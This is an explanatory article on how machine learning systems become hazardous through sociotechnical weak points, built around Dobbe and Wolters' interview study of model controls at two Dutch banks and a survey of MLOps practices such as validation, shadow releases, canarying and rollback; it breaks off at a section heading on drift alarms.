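# How well current practices address sociotechnical vulnerabilities behind machine learning hazards

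## How machine learning systems become hazardous, and which practices are meant to prevent it

A machine learning model is a mathematical model that a computer fits to examples, so it can make predictions without a programmer writing the rules. Banks use such models to flag suspicious payments, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for a hearing, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and public authorities to look for fraud. Some of the harm they do comes from wrong predictions. The rest comes from the goal the designers chose, the way staff read a score, changes in the world after the model went live, or wrongly accused people having no one to turn to. Researchers call such weak points sociotechnical vulnerabilities. Developers, the organisations that use models, and regulators all have practices for making machine learning safe, but how far those practices address these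 vulnerabilities is disputed.

### Losses, hazards and vulnerabilities

This section's vocabulary comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as harm to anything the people concerned value, such as a life, a vehicle, a reputation or private information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. A vulnerability is a weakness in an application or its setting from which a hazard can arise.

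An incident on Washington State ferries shows how vulnerabilities, hazards and losses connect. A local car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. The vulnerability was the device's design, which did not account for travel by boat. The hazard was that cars on the deck would not start. The loss was the halt in ferry service until enough tow trucks arrived.

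Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because designers control only some of what happens. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, the wind may carry it to a town or out to sea. Engineers have considerable control over the release but none over the wind. A hazard must also be a state the system should never enter. Flying too close to another aircraft is a hazard, but flight itself is not, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because flying is its purpose. In a benefits office, the equivalent might be a caseworker treating an unchecked fraud score as proof that a family committed fraud. Whether the family then loses its home depends partly on its savings, which the office does not control.

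### Unsafe without a broken part

The device on the ferries did what its makers had built it to do, and nothing broke. Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) distinguishes such cases from failures by using a strict definition, under which a part fails when it does not perform the function set by its requirements. By this definition, the parts behind the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on arrival, had not failed. The landing legs produced spurious sensor signals when they unfolded, which was normal for those legs. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so their program shut down the descent engines some forty metres above the surface. The designers had not considered how the legs and software would interact.

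Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A plant can reliably produce chemicals for years while leaking poison, and an operator who ignores a bad instruction is unreliable but may prevent an accident. Leveson's account of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge with the loss of 193 lives, extends the point to organisations. The people who designed the ship, planned the berth and drew up the timetable each made sensible decisions given the information they had. An individual failure also contributed, because the crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep. But a sister ship had once crossed to Zeebrugge safely with its doors open, so the open doors alone do not explain the disaster.

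Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to machine learning in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's quality. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a real fraud, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC and scores on fairness or robustness benchmarks measure properties of the model and its test data. Kroll and colleagues regard such properties as necessary for responsible design, but argue that they do not establish safety because they leave out what people do with the output.

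A fairness guarantee for a model's recommendations may not hold for the decisions people make with them. In many American courts, judges deciding bail see a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that a vendor may guarantee a limit on racial disparity in the tool's recommendations, but judges follow those recommendations only some of the time. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so its recommendations show no disparity. If judges then release half of those 30 in one group and none in the other, the courts detain 15 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 30 in the second, even though the model has not changed.

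Examples like these prove that a system can be unsafe even when every part works correctly. They don't show how much of the harm from machine learning arises this way, and a badly inaccurate model is dangerous regardless of the system around it.

### Where the system ends

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) defines a sociotechnical AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, where institutions are the rules people follow. In the bail example, the artefact is the scoring software, the people include judges, probation officers and defendants, and the institutions include bail law and court procedure. Kroll and colleagues use a broader definition that includes procurement, incentives, cultural beliefs, and political and economic forces.

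A wider system boundary takes in more causes, but any one person can change a smaller share of them. Leveson and Thomas therefore advise analysts to include the parts over which designers have some control. Selbst and colleagues concede that designing for every social contingency is impossible, and ask that the boundary include at least one social element along with the technical ones. The broad definition is not especially controversial. The International AI Safety Report, to which *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds, already counts organisational structures and human factors as part of system safety. The disagreement is over what developers and users do about these factors.

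Selbst and colleagues had put the problem in terms of abstraction, the habit in computer science of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. They named five traps into which this habit leads:

- The Framing Trap is the failure to model the whole system over which a goal such as fairness is supposed to hold. The bail guarantee is an instance.
- The Portability Trap is the reuse of a tool built for one social setting in another where its assumptions do not hold.
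- The Formalism Trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a concept such as fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and remains open to political dispute.
- The Ripple Effect Trap is the failure to see that a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- The Solutionism Trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology at all.

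The traps are warnings to designers, mostly about choices made before a system is deployed. None is mainly about errors that spread into other systems or about who is accountable for the result.

### Eight dimensions of vulnerability

*Guiding the specification of sociotechnical Machine Learning systems* (Wolters, 2022), a master's thesis that Roel Dobbe supervised at Delft University of Technology, offers a broader scheme. Wolters and Dobbe drew twenty-four distinct vulnerabilities, including runaway feedback loops, inaccurate explanations and unclear responsibilities, from published accounts of what goes wrong when models enter use. They grouped these into eight dimensions using grounded theory, an inductive method in which the researcher moves back and forth between the material and provisional categories instead of starting from a fixed list. They then used the dimensions in interviews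 about machine learning projects at two Dutch banks.

*Misspecification* means that designers aim the system at the wrong goal, or leave out people, rules or tasks that matter. It can happen because the parties never agreed on the goal, or because the design missed a goal they had agreed on. Kroll and colleagues cite an American model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used health costs as a stand-in for the severity of illness. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their proxy concealed it.

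*Bias and error* covers outputs that are wrong, or wrong more often for some groups than for others. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Wolters, it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups. As Selbst and colleagues observe, there is no mathematical way to choose between conflicting measures of fairness, so even this dimension, the most technical of the eight, involves a social decision.

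*Interpretation* concerns how people read, trust, misread or over-rely on an output. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla stressed the driver's duty to stay engaged. American accident investigators acknowledged human error but found, as Dobbe recounts, that the design had permitted over-reliance by letting drivers disengage for long periods.

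*Performative behaviour* occurs when people change what they do because of a model, and so change the outcomes it predicts. A police force that sends more patrols where a model forecasts crime will make more arrests there. If developers retrain the model on those arrests, the model will forecast crime in the same streets again, whatever the true level of crime. Dobbe argues that no correction inside the model can prevent this loop, because the distortion comes from police practice.

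*Adaptation* means that users work around a system or use it for purposes it was not designed for. Wolters gives the example of a software platform on which a person must approve each new version of a model before release. Under time pressure, that person may click the button without checking the model, which defeats the safeguard. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) illustrates a change of purpose by comparing a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring program that gives feedback on ungraded homework with the same program marking national exams. An education authority that moved the program from homework to exams would create a serious hazard even if the code stayed the same.

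*Dynamic change* occurs when data, rules or circumstances shift after a system goes live. Engineers distinguish between data shift and concept drift. In a data shift, the distribution of the model's inputs changes, for example when a court starts to see younger defendants than those in the training data. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the predicted outcome changes, for example when the court begins to send reminders and defendants who would once have missed a hearing now turn up. Monitoring the inputs can reveal that defendants are younger, but someone has to compare predictions with actual outcomes to detect the effect of the reminders.

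*Downstream impact* arises when errors and decisions spread to other systems, registers and processes. Dobbe describes government organisations that share data registers and make decisions about the same households. If one records a mistaken suspicion of fraud, another may later read it as fact, with no sign that it began as a model's prediction.

*Accountability* means that someone is clearly answerable for outcomes and that the people affected can contest them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and the country's data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that analysing how a false accusation would affect a family would have led to proper legal protection and due process. However, safety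 researchers know from other industries that staff stop reporting mistakes when their organisation answers every mistake with blame.

The eight dimensions overlap by design. A false alarm that a human reader fails to notice belongs under both "bias and error" and "interpretation". The Tesla crash does too, because the investigators also found that the car's control system could not identify a truck crossing its path. The scheme is therefore better for finding problems than for counting them, and a practice that addresses one dimension may not prevent an incident that also involves another.

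### Three families of practice

Developers have the most elaborate routines. They clean data, test models on cases held back from training, and increasingly organise the work as MLOps, a set of practices for building, testing, releasing and monitoring models. Software pipelines check each new version and deliver it for use, and in some set-ups new data or falling performance triggers retraining automatically. Version records let a team trace which model and data produced a given output. Wolters credits MLOps with improving traceability and control over time, but criticises the automatic check for covering only the model. A new version can pass the check and still require staff to read the output differently or a department to change its procedure.

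The deployer, the organisation that applies the system to real cases, sets the norms of use. These cover who sees an output, what training that person gets, when to overrule the model and which uses are prohibited. The most prominent norm is that a human reviewer must check an output before it takes effect. Actual work can differ from the written norms, and system safety treats this as a matter of design. One of Leveson's lessons, as Dobbe presents them, is that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so an organisation that wants fewer errors has to change working conditions.

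Governance is the work of managers, auditors, legislators and courts. Managers assign responsibility and approve or stop projects. Auditors and assessors examine a system's risks and its effects on people, before or after launch. Legislators and courts set limits from outside. In 2020, for example, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government tool for profiling people at risk of committing fraud, was unlawful, as was the legislation behind it. Tan and colleagues argue that most frameworks for assessing impact define "risk" and "harm" poorly, which can lead assessors to record the harms that are easiest to measure.

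There are four competing views on what is enough to prevent these hazards. The first is that good engineering is enough, provided developers specify, test, document and monitor their models properly. Leveson, Dobbe, and Kroll and colleagues argue instead that safety has to be analysed at the level of the whole system, with methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to find hazards in how people and machines control one another. A third view favours binding duties, because organisations will not do either kind of work dependably unless they are penalised for neglecting it. Tan and colleagues hold that accountability cannot exist without the threat of consequences. The most restrictive view is that some systems should not be built. Leveson observes in her book that not building a nuclear bomb is the surest protection against its accidental detonation, and Selbst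 and colleagues call for heavy resistance to a new technology where the social setting is too complex to model.

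## What a study of two Dutch banks found

Judging these four views requires knowing what organisations already do. In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) used the eight dimensions to examine how far existing practices of design, use and governance at two Dutch banks address the vulnerabilities behind hazards. They found many controls on the models but few on how people used them.

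### Eighteen interviews and two projects

Dobbe and Wolters interviewed eighteen people in late 2021 and early 2022. Seven worked at Bank A, three at Bank B, and one at the external engineering firm that had built Bank B's model. These eleven included managers, data scientists, engineers, a privacy officer and, at each bank, one person who worked with a model's output. The other seven represented two regulators and five civil society organisations. The regulators were the Dutch Data Protection Authority and De Nederlandsche Bank, the country's central bank, which also supervises commercial banks. The civil society organisations were Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom, Privacy First, Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten (a platform for the protection of civil rights) and Waag, which studies the social role of technology.

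The researchers first sorted interview passages under the eight dimensions to see which dimensions each project had addressed. They then went through the interviews again without fixed categories and identified seven recurring challenges. They did not interview any customers. Wolters, whose thesis gives a fuller account of the same interviews, treats the civil society organisations as representatives of the citizens about whom models make decisions.

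Bank A used machine learning to detect financial crime. Dutch law requires banks to investigate customers and to report unusual transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit. The bank had a system of fixed rules that raised alerts about suspicious transactions, and analysts investigated the customers involved. Many of the alerts were false alarms. The bank's data scientists therefore built a filter, a model that predicts which alerts are genuine and forwards only those to the analysts. They also built a model to detect suspicious behaviour that the rules miss. The analysts treat the output as one source of information and decide whether another department should review the customer further. Finally, the bank reports suspicious customers to the Financial Intelligence Unit.

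Bank B used machine learning for marketing. It was losing money on payment and savings accounts and wanted more customers to invest. A few times a year, it had emailed information about investing to every private customer without an investment account. The engineering firm replaced this with a model that uses seven input variables to estimate how likely each customer is to start investing at a given moment. Every week the model lists the customers whose probability exceeds a threshold. A marketing analyst reviews the list and passes it to the email system.

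Errors could do much more harm at Bank A than at Bank B. At Bank A, an error could lead to an investigation of an innocent customer or allow money laundering to continue unnoticed. Staff at Bank B said the worst outcome was that customers might get repeated emails, or emails they had opted out of.

### Whose goals the systems served

Both banks did a fair amount of work on specification. Bank A had a framework that told data scientists when to seek approval from legal, privacy, risk and ethics staff. According to Wolters, some earlier teams at the bank had built complete systems before consulting risk and compliance staff, who then found that the systems broke the rules or carried too much risk. At Bank B, the engineering firm interviewed the staff involved, wrote a business case and negotiated requirements with them before building anything.

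Bank A's analysts joined the project only when the model was ready for testing. By then, the data scientists had written technical descriptions of its features, which the analysts needed for their investigations but could not understand. A group of analysts had to write a translation document and working instructions for their colleagues. The problem arose because nobody had involved the analysts in writing the descriptions, even though the manager of data science knew that a system would have no value if its users did not understand the output.

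Bank B's project avoided this mistake. The firm chose a simpler model and simpler features so that the marketing analyst could understand them and explain them to others. Early consultation probably helped, but a marketing model with seven features is also easier to describe than a model of financial crime.

Bank B had a different specification problem. The firm had automated the transfer of the model's output to the bank's analysis system, but the transfer regularly failed. For this reason, and because the marketing analyst had stressed the importance of checking the output, the bank changed the process so that the analyst checks the list before transferring it. This check was the bank's main safeguard against a bad list, but the marketing manager told Wolters that the bank had not consciously decided to have a person in the process. It needed one because its technical systems could not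 interact.

Neither bank designed its system around what would be fair to customers. Bank A wanted to reduce false alerts because they wasted analysts' time, and its staff did not mention investigating innocent customers as a problem in itself. Fewer false alerts are good for customers too, but the bank also accepted a less accurate model, with more false alerts, to miss fewer criminals. It could not weigh that trade-off properly without considering how an investigation harms an innocent customer. At Bank B, selecting the customers most likely to invest might help people who are already wealthy become wealthier, while others who could benefit from investing never get an email.

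The representative of Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten described a more harmful misspecification outside the banks. Two organisations had collected data on the hours people worked and invoiced. One counted only hours on site, while the other also counted preparation time. A third party combined the datasets to look for fraud, and the resulting model led to false accusations, even though each dataset may have been correct by its own definition.

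### Checks on the model, and a model nobody had tried out

Bank A's controls against error were the most thorough that Dobbe and Wolters found. A second data scientist checked every piece of code. An independent validation team then examined the model, its code and the choices behind it before release. The models ran monthly, and before each run's output went to the analysts, the data scientists compared performance and feature distributions with those from training. Wolters adds that each model was valid for a limited period, after which the bank required either extensive new checks or a new version.

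A third model at the bank still went wrong. Its developers had not tested it in the case-management software, the program analysts use to handle alerts. When the first real output appeared there, some alerts contained no transactions, and others referred to features that the analysts could not see in the customer's account. The analysts had to work with this output, and the bank had not released a corrected version by the time of the interview.

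The validation team's task was to examine the model on its own, so even a careful review could miss a fault that appeared only in the analysts' software. Human validators can miss the same kind of fault as the automatic checks in MLOps if their assignment is equally narrow. An analyst testing a handful of real alerts might have noticed that some were empty.

Bank B found an error in its model only after release. The model had overfitted to one feature, meaning it relied too heavily on a pattern peculiar to its training data. The bank had only eighteen months of data and needed most of it for training, so the test set lacked the exceptional cases that would have revealed the problem. After release, the bank generally trusted the model to work as expected.

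Both banks tried to prevent bias by leaving out certain data. Bank B's project team relied on intuition when it excluded gender and postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. Removing an input does not prove that a model treats groups equally, since other features may carry the same information. At Bank A, the data scientists wanted to test whether the models contained proxies for gender, age, ethnicity or origin. The privacy office refused the tests for ethnicity and origin because these are sensitive personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. As a result, the bank could not find out whether its models discriminated on those grounds. Dobbe and Wolters treat the refusal as an interpretation of the law, which allows such processing if there is a clear and proportionate reason.

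Wolters reports that the possibility of false alerts falling more often on some groups of customers played only a limited role in Bank A's project. The study gives no error rates for any of the models, overall or by group, so it describes how the banks looked for errors and bias but cannot establish how much of either there was.

### What people could make of the output

Bank A gave its analysts considerable help interpreting the model's output. The system highlighted the three features and the transactions that had contributed most to it, and new users received training and written instructions. The analyst in the study found the output easy to interpret with the translation document at hand, but thought analysts had become more likely to interpret the same information differently. The old rules had used far fewer factors.

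Wolters reports that the bank reviewed up to three investigation reports per analyst every two weeks to check whether the analyst had identified the risks and taken the right next steps. But the manager of data science acknowledged that nobody evaluated how the analysts interacted with the model. If one analyst treated almost every alert as genuine while a colleague dismissed half of them, each report might still seem reasonable on its own. The bank would notice the difference only if it compared the two analysts' decisions on similar alerts.

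At Bank B, the marketing analyst received only customer numbers, not the reasons the model had chosen those customers. The analyst could check whether someone had opted out of emails, but not whether the selection made sense. The analyst considered this role very important, complained of too few tools and too little guidance, and wanted reports that described the selected customers. The external engineer, however, saw no great risk of human bias because the analyst mainly performed checks, and a marketer thought the role reduced mistakes. They may have been right about opt-outs, which a person can verify from a customer number, but the check offered almost no protection against errors in the selection itself.

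Representatives of Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom said that many organisations use a human reviewer to dispel concerns about machine learning, but that preventing harm requires much more. An engineer at Bank A said that "a very good model can lead to terrible outcomes" if the decision-making process is badly designed.

### Changes in behaviour that few people discussed

Hardly anyone at the banks talked about performative behaviour, and no one in the email project did. In the financial crime project, Dobbe and Wolters found one relevant comment, that analysts had said they could not or did not want to work with the models' output. This is evidence of resistance to a new tool, but not of a model changing the outcomes it predicts.

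Dobbe and Wolters suggest that the staff may have been unaware of the issue, or that it mattered less in these projects. The choice of questions may also explain why the staff said so little about it. The interview guide that Wolters published includes a question for bank staff about whether a model could change its users' behaviour, but none about whether customers might change theirs. The interviewers could depart from the guide, but the staff's near silence is weak evidence that the banks had never considered the issue.

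Performative behaviour is an obvious concern for a model used to detect money launderers. The representative of De Nederlandsche Bank said that criminals could evade detection more easily if they learned how such a model worked, and that people debating explainability paid little attention to this. Amnesty International's representative argued that organisations could tell people which personal characteristics a model uses without publishing all its code. The representative thought this would not help anyone evade the model, because people cannot change characteristics such as nationality, age, postcode or salary. The argument is convincing for age but less so for postcode and salary, which people can change.

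Employees may also change how they make decisions. The Data Protection Authority's representative warned that targets for accepting or rejecting a model's output influence the decisions. Waag's representative thought that people feel less ownership of a decision when a model is involved.

The study found more evidence of adaptation. Bank A's analysts had to learn a new way of working and at first struggled to see what the output implied about the actual risk of money laundering, so they held intensive feedback sessions with the data scientists. Staff made little use of some other models that the bank had put into production, either because they did not trust them or because nobody had prepared for the changes needed in their work. The translation document was also a useful adaptation, since the analysts were repairing a fault in the design. An organisation that discouraged every departure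 from the planned process would lose repairs like this one.

At Bank B, the marketing analyst could change the model's threshold to select more or fewer customers. The firm had built in this flexibility, but the analyst had instructions not to use it often because frequent changes made the system hard to evaluate.

Amnesty International's representative said that organisations often start using a system for purposes beyond its original one. No other civil society representative had encountered examples of adaptation, and Dobbe and Wolters infer that it was not a prominent concern for the external interviewees. However, the guide for those interviews has a question on each of the other seven dimensions but none on adaptation.

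### Changing data and travelling results

Bank A required new versions of a model to pass a series of governance checks, but not changes to the source data, which could alter the model's output just as much. The IT department owned the data, so the data scientists had to stay in constant contact with that department to learn of changes. Bank B divided responsibilities in the same way, and other departments did not always tell the marketing team about changes that could stop the model from working properly.

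Bank A's data scientists tracked feature distributions, the number of alerts and the rate of false positives. This monitoring offered some protection because it could reveal a change in the data or a rise in false alarms, but it did not directly measure how many criminals the models missed. If the filter wrongly holds back a genuine alert, no analyst will discover the mistake unless the bank also checks a sample of the alerts that the filter rejected.

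Bank B did not continuously monitor its model, according to Wolters. A few times a year, the project team reviewed commercial results such as the share of customers who started investing and the amounts they invested. A rising stock market might keep these figures high even if the model had become worse at choosing customers. When share prices fell in March 2020 at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the model faced conditions absent from its training data, and its output became too unreliable to use. The bank also depended on the external firm to make any adjustments to the model.

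Most of the civil society representatives could imagine a problem with dynamic change but had never come across one, whereas the bank employees readily recognised it. This difference makes sense, because an outsider who sees an unfair decision cannot easily know that someone altered a data field the month before. The representative of De Nederlandsche Bank said regulators face a related difficulty, because a model that keeps learning may comply with the rules on the day of an inspection and break them a week later.

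Bank A had also taken precautions against downstream impact. It mostly used its most reliable data sources for machine learning. A department that wanted to use a model's output for another purpose needed a data-sharing agreement or permission from the data scientist who developed the model. Even so, the privacy officer said it was a major challenge to keep track of where outputs were being used. At Bank B, no other process used the model's output, although the marketing analyst thought this could change.

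The study contains little about what happened to customers after an analyst at Bank A marked them as suspicious. Dobbe and Wolters limited their analysis to the immediate context of use, and they did not interview anyone from the department that conducted the further review or from the Financial Intelligence Unit. A mistaken suspicion could do the most damage in those later stages. The study therefore provides more evidence about whether Bank A controlled access to its outputs than about whether errors spread.

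### Who could answer for a decision

Bank A divided responsibility clearly. The data science team was responsible for the model, the machine learning engineers for its implementation, and the analysts for deciding whether a customer needed further review. The head of the financial crime department was ultimately responsible for all of it. Staff could also reproduce an output by tracing the model version and features that produced it.

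Explaining a decision to a customer was harder. Employees kept leaving the bank, and the privacy officer feared that eventually nobody would know how a particular model worked. The bank kept extensive documentation to reduce this risk. Explaining the model was also not enough to explain the final decision, which depended partly on the analyst's judgement, so the bank required analysts to work in a uniform way to reduce this problem.

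Bank B had not formally defined who was responsible for the model and its output. Its staff could not fully explain to customers why the model had selected them. The system overwrote the final selection every week, so reconstructing an old one would require matching the model's output against records of sent emails. Customers could at least unsubscribe, which is an adequate remedy for an unwanted email but would not help someone under investigation for financial crime.

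The external interviewees saw accountability as a serious problem beyond these two projects. The representative of De Nederlandsche Bank said that a financial institution's board is ultimately accountable for its models but often does not fully understand them. The representative of Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten said that people cannot detect an error in a decision without knowing how the organisation reached it. Clear internal responsibility, as at Bank A, does not by itself give customers a way to contest a decision.

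### Where the controls were

The table orders the findings from Dobbe and Wolters and from Wolters by what each control covered, starting with the model and ending with its effects on people.

| Object of control | Bank A: financial crime | Bank B: investment emails |
|---|---|---|
| Model before release | Code review by a second data scientist; independent validation team | Code review by a second person; trial run in the background |
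| Model in operation | Monthly performance check; limited period of validity | Commercial review a few times a year |
| Source data | No governance checks on changes; regular contact with the IT department | No reliable notice of changes |
| Use of the output | Training, instructions and explanations; regular review of reports; no evaluation of how analysts and model interact | Basic checks on customer numbers; no evaluation of the reviewer's role |
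| Fairness to customers | Interest in bias tests, but a ban on those for ethnicity and origin | Exclusion of gender and postcode by intuition |

The pattern is clearest at Bank A, which had the expertise and resources to control its models well. Bank B had fewer controls of every kind, but its limited monitoring may have been proportionate to the modest harm a marketing email can do. The researchers found vulnerabilities at both banks, some of which had already caused trouble for staff, but they knew of no customer who had suffered a serious loss.

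The selection of interviewees might have exaggerated the pattern. Only two of the eleven people on the project side used a model's output in their daily work, so the researchers heard more from people who build and manage models. But some of the most important evidence of weak controls came from these builders and managers. The manager of data science, who had no obvious reason to invent the criticism, volunteered that the bank did not consider human bias well enough.

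Two projects cannot show how common the pattern is. Both were in banking, a highly regulated and cautious sector. Companies with no validation team or privacy office may well have weaker controls, although less regulation might also make it easier to test for ethnic bias. The researchers' general map of MLOps practices is also based on a narrow sample, because all the organisations sampled relied on one external company to develop those practices. Dobbe and Wolters recommend further studies in other organisations, especially in less regulated sectors.

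The interviews also predate the rapid spread of generative AI that began in late 2022, and both banks used models built for one narrow task. Dobbe and Wolters believe their findings largely apply to newer systems, with some changes, but they did not test this.

### Seven challenges and ten guidelines

The second analysis of the interviews identified seven challenges. Organisations have to decide where the system's boundaries lie, deal with vulnerabilities that emerge only in use, and understand the risks of combining human judgement with a model. They also have to recognise hazards in the data, develop knowledge and a common language among people with different expertise, make models and outcomes transparent, and work out what regulations require in practice.

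At Bank A, the lack of a common language meant that the validation team did not talk to the operational staff about whether a model would fit into their work. Because of secrecy, civil society groups often learn about a system only after it has harmed someone, and they become suspicious of organisations that disclose nothing, including those that are making a real effort. Companies have reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing criminals from gaming a model. Bank A's privacy officer said that there was little external supervision and would have welcomed guidance from the authorities. At the time, De Nederlandsche Bank hardly looked at machine learning in its daily supervision.

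Dobbe and Wolters responded with ten guidelines, which Wolters explains in more detail:

1. Form a multidisciplinary team at the start, including future users of the system.
2. Let this team define the system's boundaries, which should include the decision-making process and the people it affects.
3. Identify vulnerabilities while specifying the system, and plan how to prevent or monitor them.
4. Write an initial specification of the whole system before starting to develop the model.
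5. Create channels for feedback during both development and operation.
6. Specify how to monitor and evaluate the whole system, including decisions by people.
7. Test the whole system in its real setting before the organisation relies on it.
8. Be transparent about the system, for example through a public register of algorithms and a channel for complaints.
9. Build knowledge and communication, for example by teaching board members the basics of machine learning.
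10. Establish good management and a culture in which staff can raise problems without fear of blame.

Several of these guidelines correspond closely to what went wrong. Bank A might not have needed a translation document if analysts had been on the team from the start. A trial in the case-management software would probably have exposed the faults in the third model. But the researchers developed the guidelines partly from these same cases, so the fit is not independent evidence that the guidelines work. Wolters planned a cycle of design and evaluation but left the evaluation to future work for lack of time.

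Following the guidelines would also be difficult. A larger team brings more conflicting interests, and Wolters acknowledges that it is hard to tell when an organisation has followed a guideline adequately. The guidelines don't settle the dispute over tests for ethnic bias either. They advise teams to consult privacy and compliance officers early, but this might only have led to the same refusal sooner at Bank A.

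Wolters wrote the thesis during an internship at Deeploy, a Dutch start-up that stands to benefit if banks decide they need better monitoring and traceability. The 2024 paper also lists Deeploy as one of Wolters's affiliations. The company's platform helps organisations deploy models, monitor them, explain their predictions and trace each prediction to a version of the model. It also lets users approve or overrule predictions. Wolters concludes that the platform partly supports guidelines 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and recommends features that would extend this support. A supervisor at Deeploy helped Wolters find people to interview, which may have influenced whose views the study includes.

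*Correction to: Toward Sociotechnical AI* (Dobbe and Wolters, 2024) made the connection more explicit by adding thanks to Deeploy for research opportunities and internship supervision. It also removed the data availability section and corrected the thesis reference, which had named the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead of Delft. It did not change any findings.

Some of the conclusions go against Deeploy's commercial interest. Wolters warns that a technical platform is not enough and that the remaining guidelines depend mainly on organisational effort. Wolters also warns that if overworked employees use the platform's feedback feature to approve every prediction, the data scientists may conclude that the model is performing very well.

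## The view that disciplined model engineering is enough

The first of the four views is that an organisation can prevent most harm from machine learning by stating what a model is for, testing it, having someone independent check it, releasing it carefully and monitoring its performance. Bank A already did much of this. Many machine learning engineers, bank supervisors and internal auditors rely on these controls, though few would claim they prevent every hazard.

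### The case for known good practice

The case rests on two claims. The first is that most failures happen because an organisation skipped a precaution that engineers already knew about. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, the chain of programs that turns incoming data into an updated model. Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a program across many computers. Slides from a later Google talk, published by the computing association USENIX (2021), list typical causes, such as new versions that engineers had not validated correctly, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

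*A Brief Overview of AI Governance for Responsible Machine Learning Systems* (Gill, Mathur and Conde, 2022) applies the same reasoning to Zillow, an American property company that used models to predict house prices and bought houses to resell. Zillow closed this business in 2021 after overpaying for houses, losing $569 million and laying off 2,000 people. Gill and colleagues argue that Zillow could have avoided or reduced the damage with independent validation, an alarm for changing market conditions, a plan for handling incidents, and continued checks by local property experts, whose role Zillow had cut back as the business grew.

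The other claim is that people can verify whether an organisation has these controls. An auditor can check whether a validator signed a report before the release date, and software can block any version without a signed report. It is much harder to check whether a team has thought seriously about a model's social setting. A regulator that oversees thousands of organisations therefore has a reason to prefer specific controls, even if they cover less.

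The second claim is stronger than the first. An outage occurs when a pipeline stops or malfunctions, but a model trained for the wrong goal can run for years without one. The American health model that used costs as a stand-in for illness would not have appeared in Google's statistics. Gill and colleagues judged Zillow from outside the company, and they work for H2O.ai, which sells machine learning software. Engineers also disagree about how much is known about good practice. Practitioners writing in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, call it "sobering" how little they understand about building, running and monitoring models well.

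### From requirements to rollback

Suppose a bank is replacing the model that ranks unusual payments by their risk of fraud. There are 10,000 such payments a day, and the bank's analysts have time to check 2,000.

The team begins by writing requirements that state what the ranking is for, who will use it and which errors matter most. It might require the model to place about 2,000 payments a day in the highest risk group. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which establishes that engineers built a system to its specification, from validation, which establishes that they built the right system. Verification is harder for machine learning because the training data largely define what counts as correct behaviour, and nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

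A second engineer then reviews the code. Many faults at this stage are mundane. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that sends metric measurements to a model that expects imperial ones. If the bank's program sent amounts in cents to a model that expected dollars, every payment would look a hundred times larger.

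The next step is independent validation by people who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval. They examine its design and assumptions, and compare its predictions with outcomes from a period outside the training data. They also look for misleading shortcuts. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a model can score well if snow also appears mostly with bears in the test photographs.

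Automated testing repeats some of these checks whenever the team changes the model. A pipeline can test the format of the data, the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy for particular groups, such as small businesses. It blocks versions that fail and records the data and code used to build those that pass. However, O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production* explains that a fixed test set is not enough when the team retrains a model because the world has changed. The test cases may come from the same outdated conditions as the old model.

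The team can therefore run the new model beside the old process, a technique that Carnegie Mellon University's *Testing in Production* calls a shadow release. For a few weeks, the new model ranks live payments, but analysts see only the old ranking. The team can compare the two rankings without affecting any customer, but it learns nothing about how analysts will react to the new one.

In a staged release, the new ranking starts to affect real decisions. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a "canary" as the part of a service that receives a change for a limited time, while the rest serves as a control. The bank might use the new model for 5% of payments and the old one for the rest. If it assigns payments to the two models at random, it can attribute a clear difference in results to the new model. The team increases the new model's share only if the results are good.

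After full release, the team monitors the model for drift and keeps a way to undo the change, known as rollback. But engineers at Google (2018) warned that an old model may not work with new inputs, and that most teams had no fallback that worked without machine learning. The bank could return to fixed rules only if someone had kept them up to date.

### What a drift alarm can miss

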